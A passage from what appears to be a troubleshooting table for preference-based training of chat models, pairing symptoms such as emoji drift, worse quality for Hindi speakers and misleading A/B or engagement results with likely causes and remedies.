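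| Emojis, lists or stock phrases increase during training | The reward, or the style of earlier turns in the prompts | Find the stage where the increase began, then clean the preference data or prompts |
| Quality drops for one group, such as Hindi speakers who get replies in English | The reward model favours the majority's answers | Add comparisons from that group and report its results separately |
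| The A/B test looks good but expert testers are uneasy | The test measures what the reward trained | Turn the concern into a specific test and hold the release until the model passes |
| Activity per user rises while fewer people use the product | Casual users are leaving | Examine new and occasional users separately |
| An early gain fades after the first week | Novelty | Keep a group on the old model for several months |
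| Offline predictions and A/B results disagree | A poor label, a predictor that misreads new answers, or unrepresentative test conversations | Check these in that order before refitting the formula |
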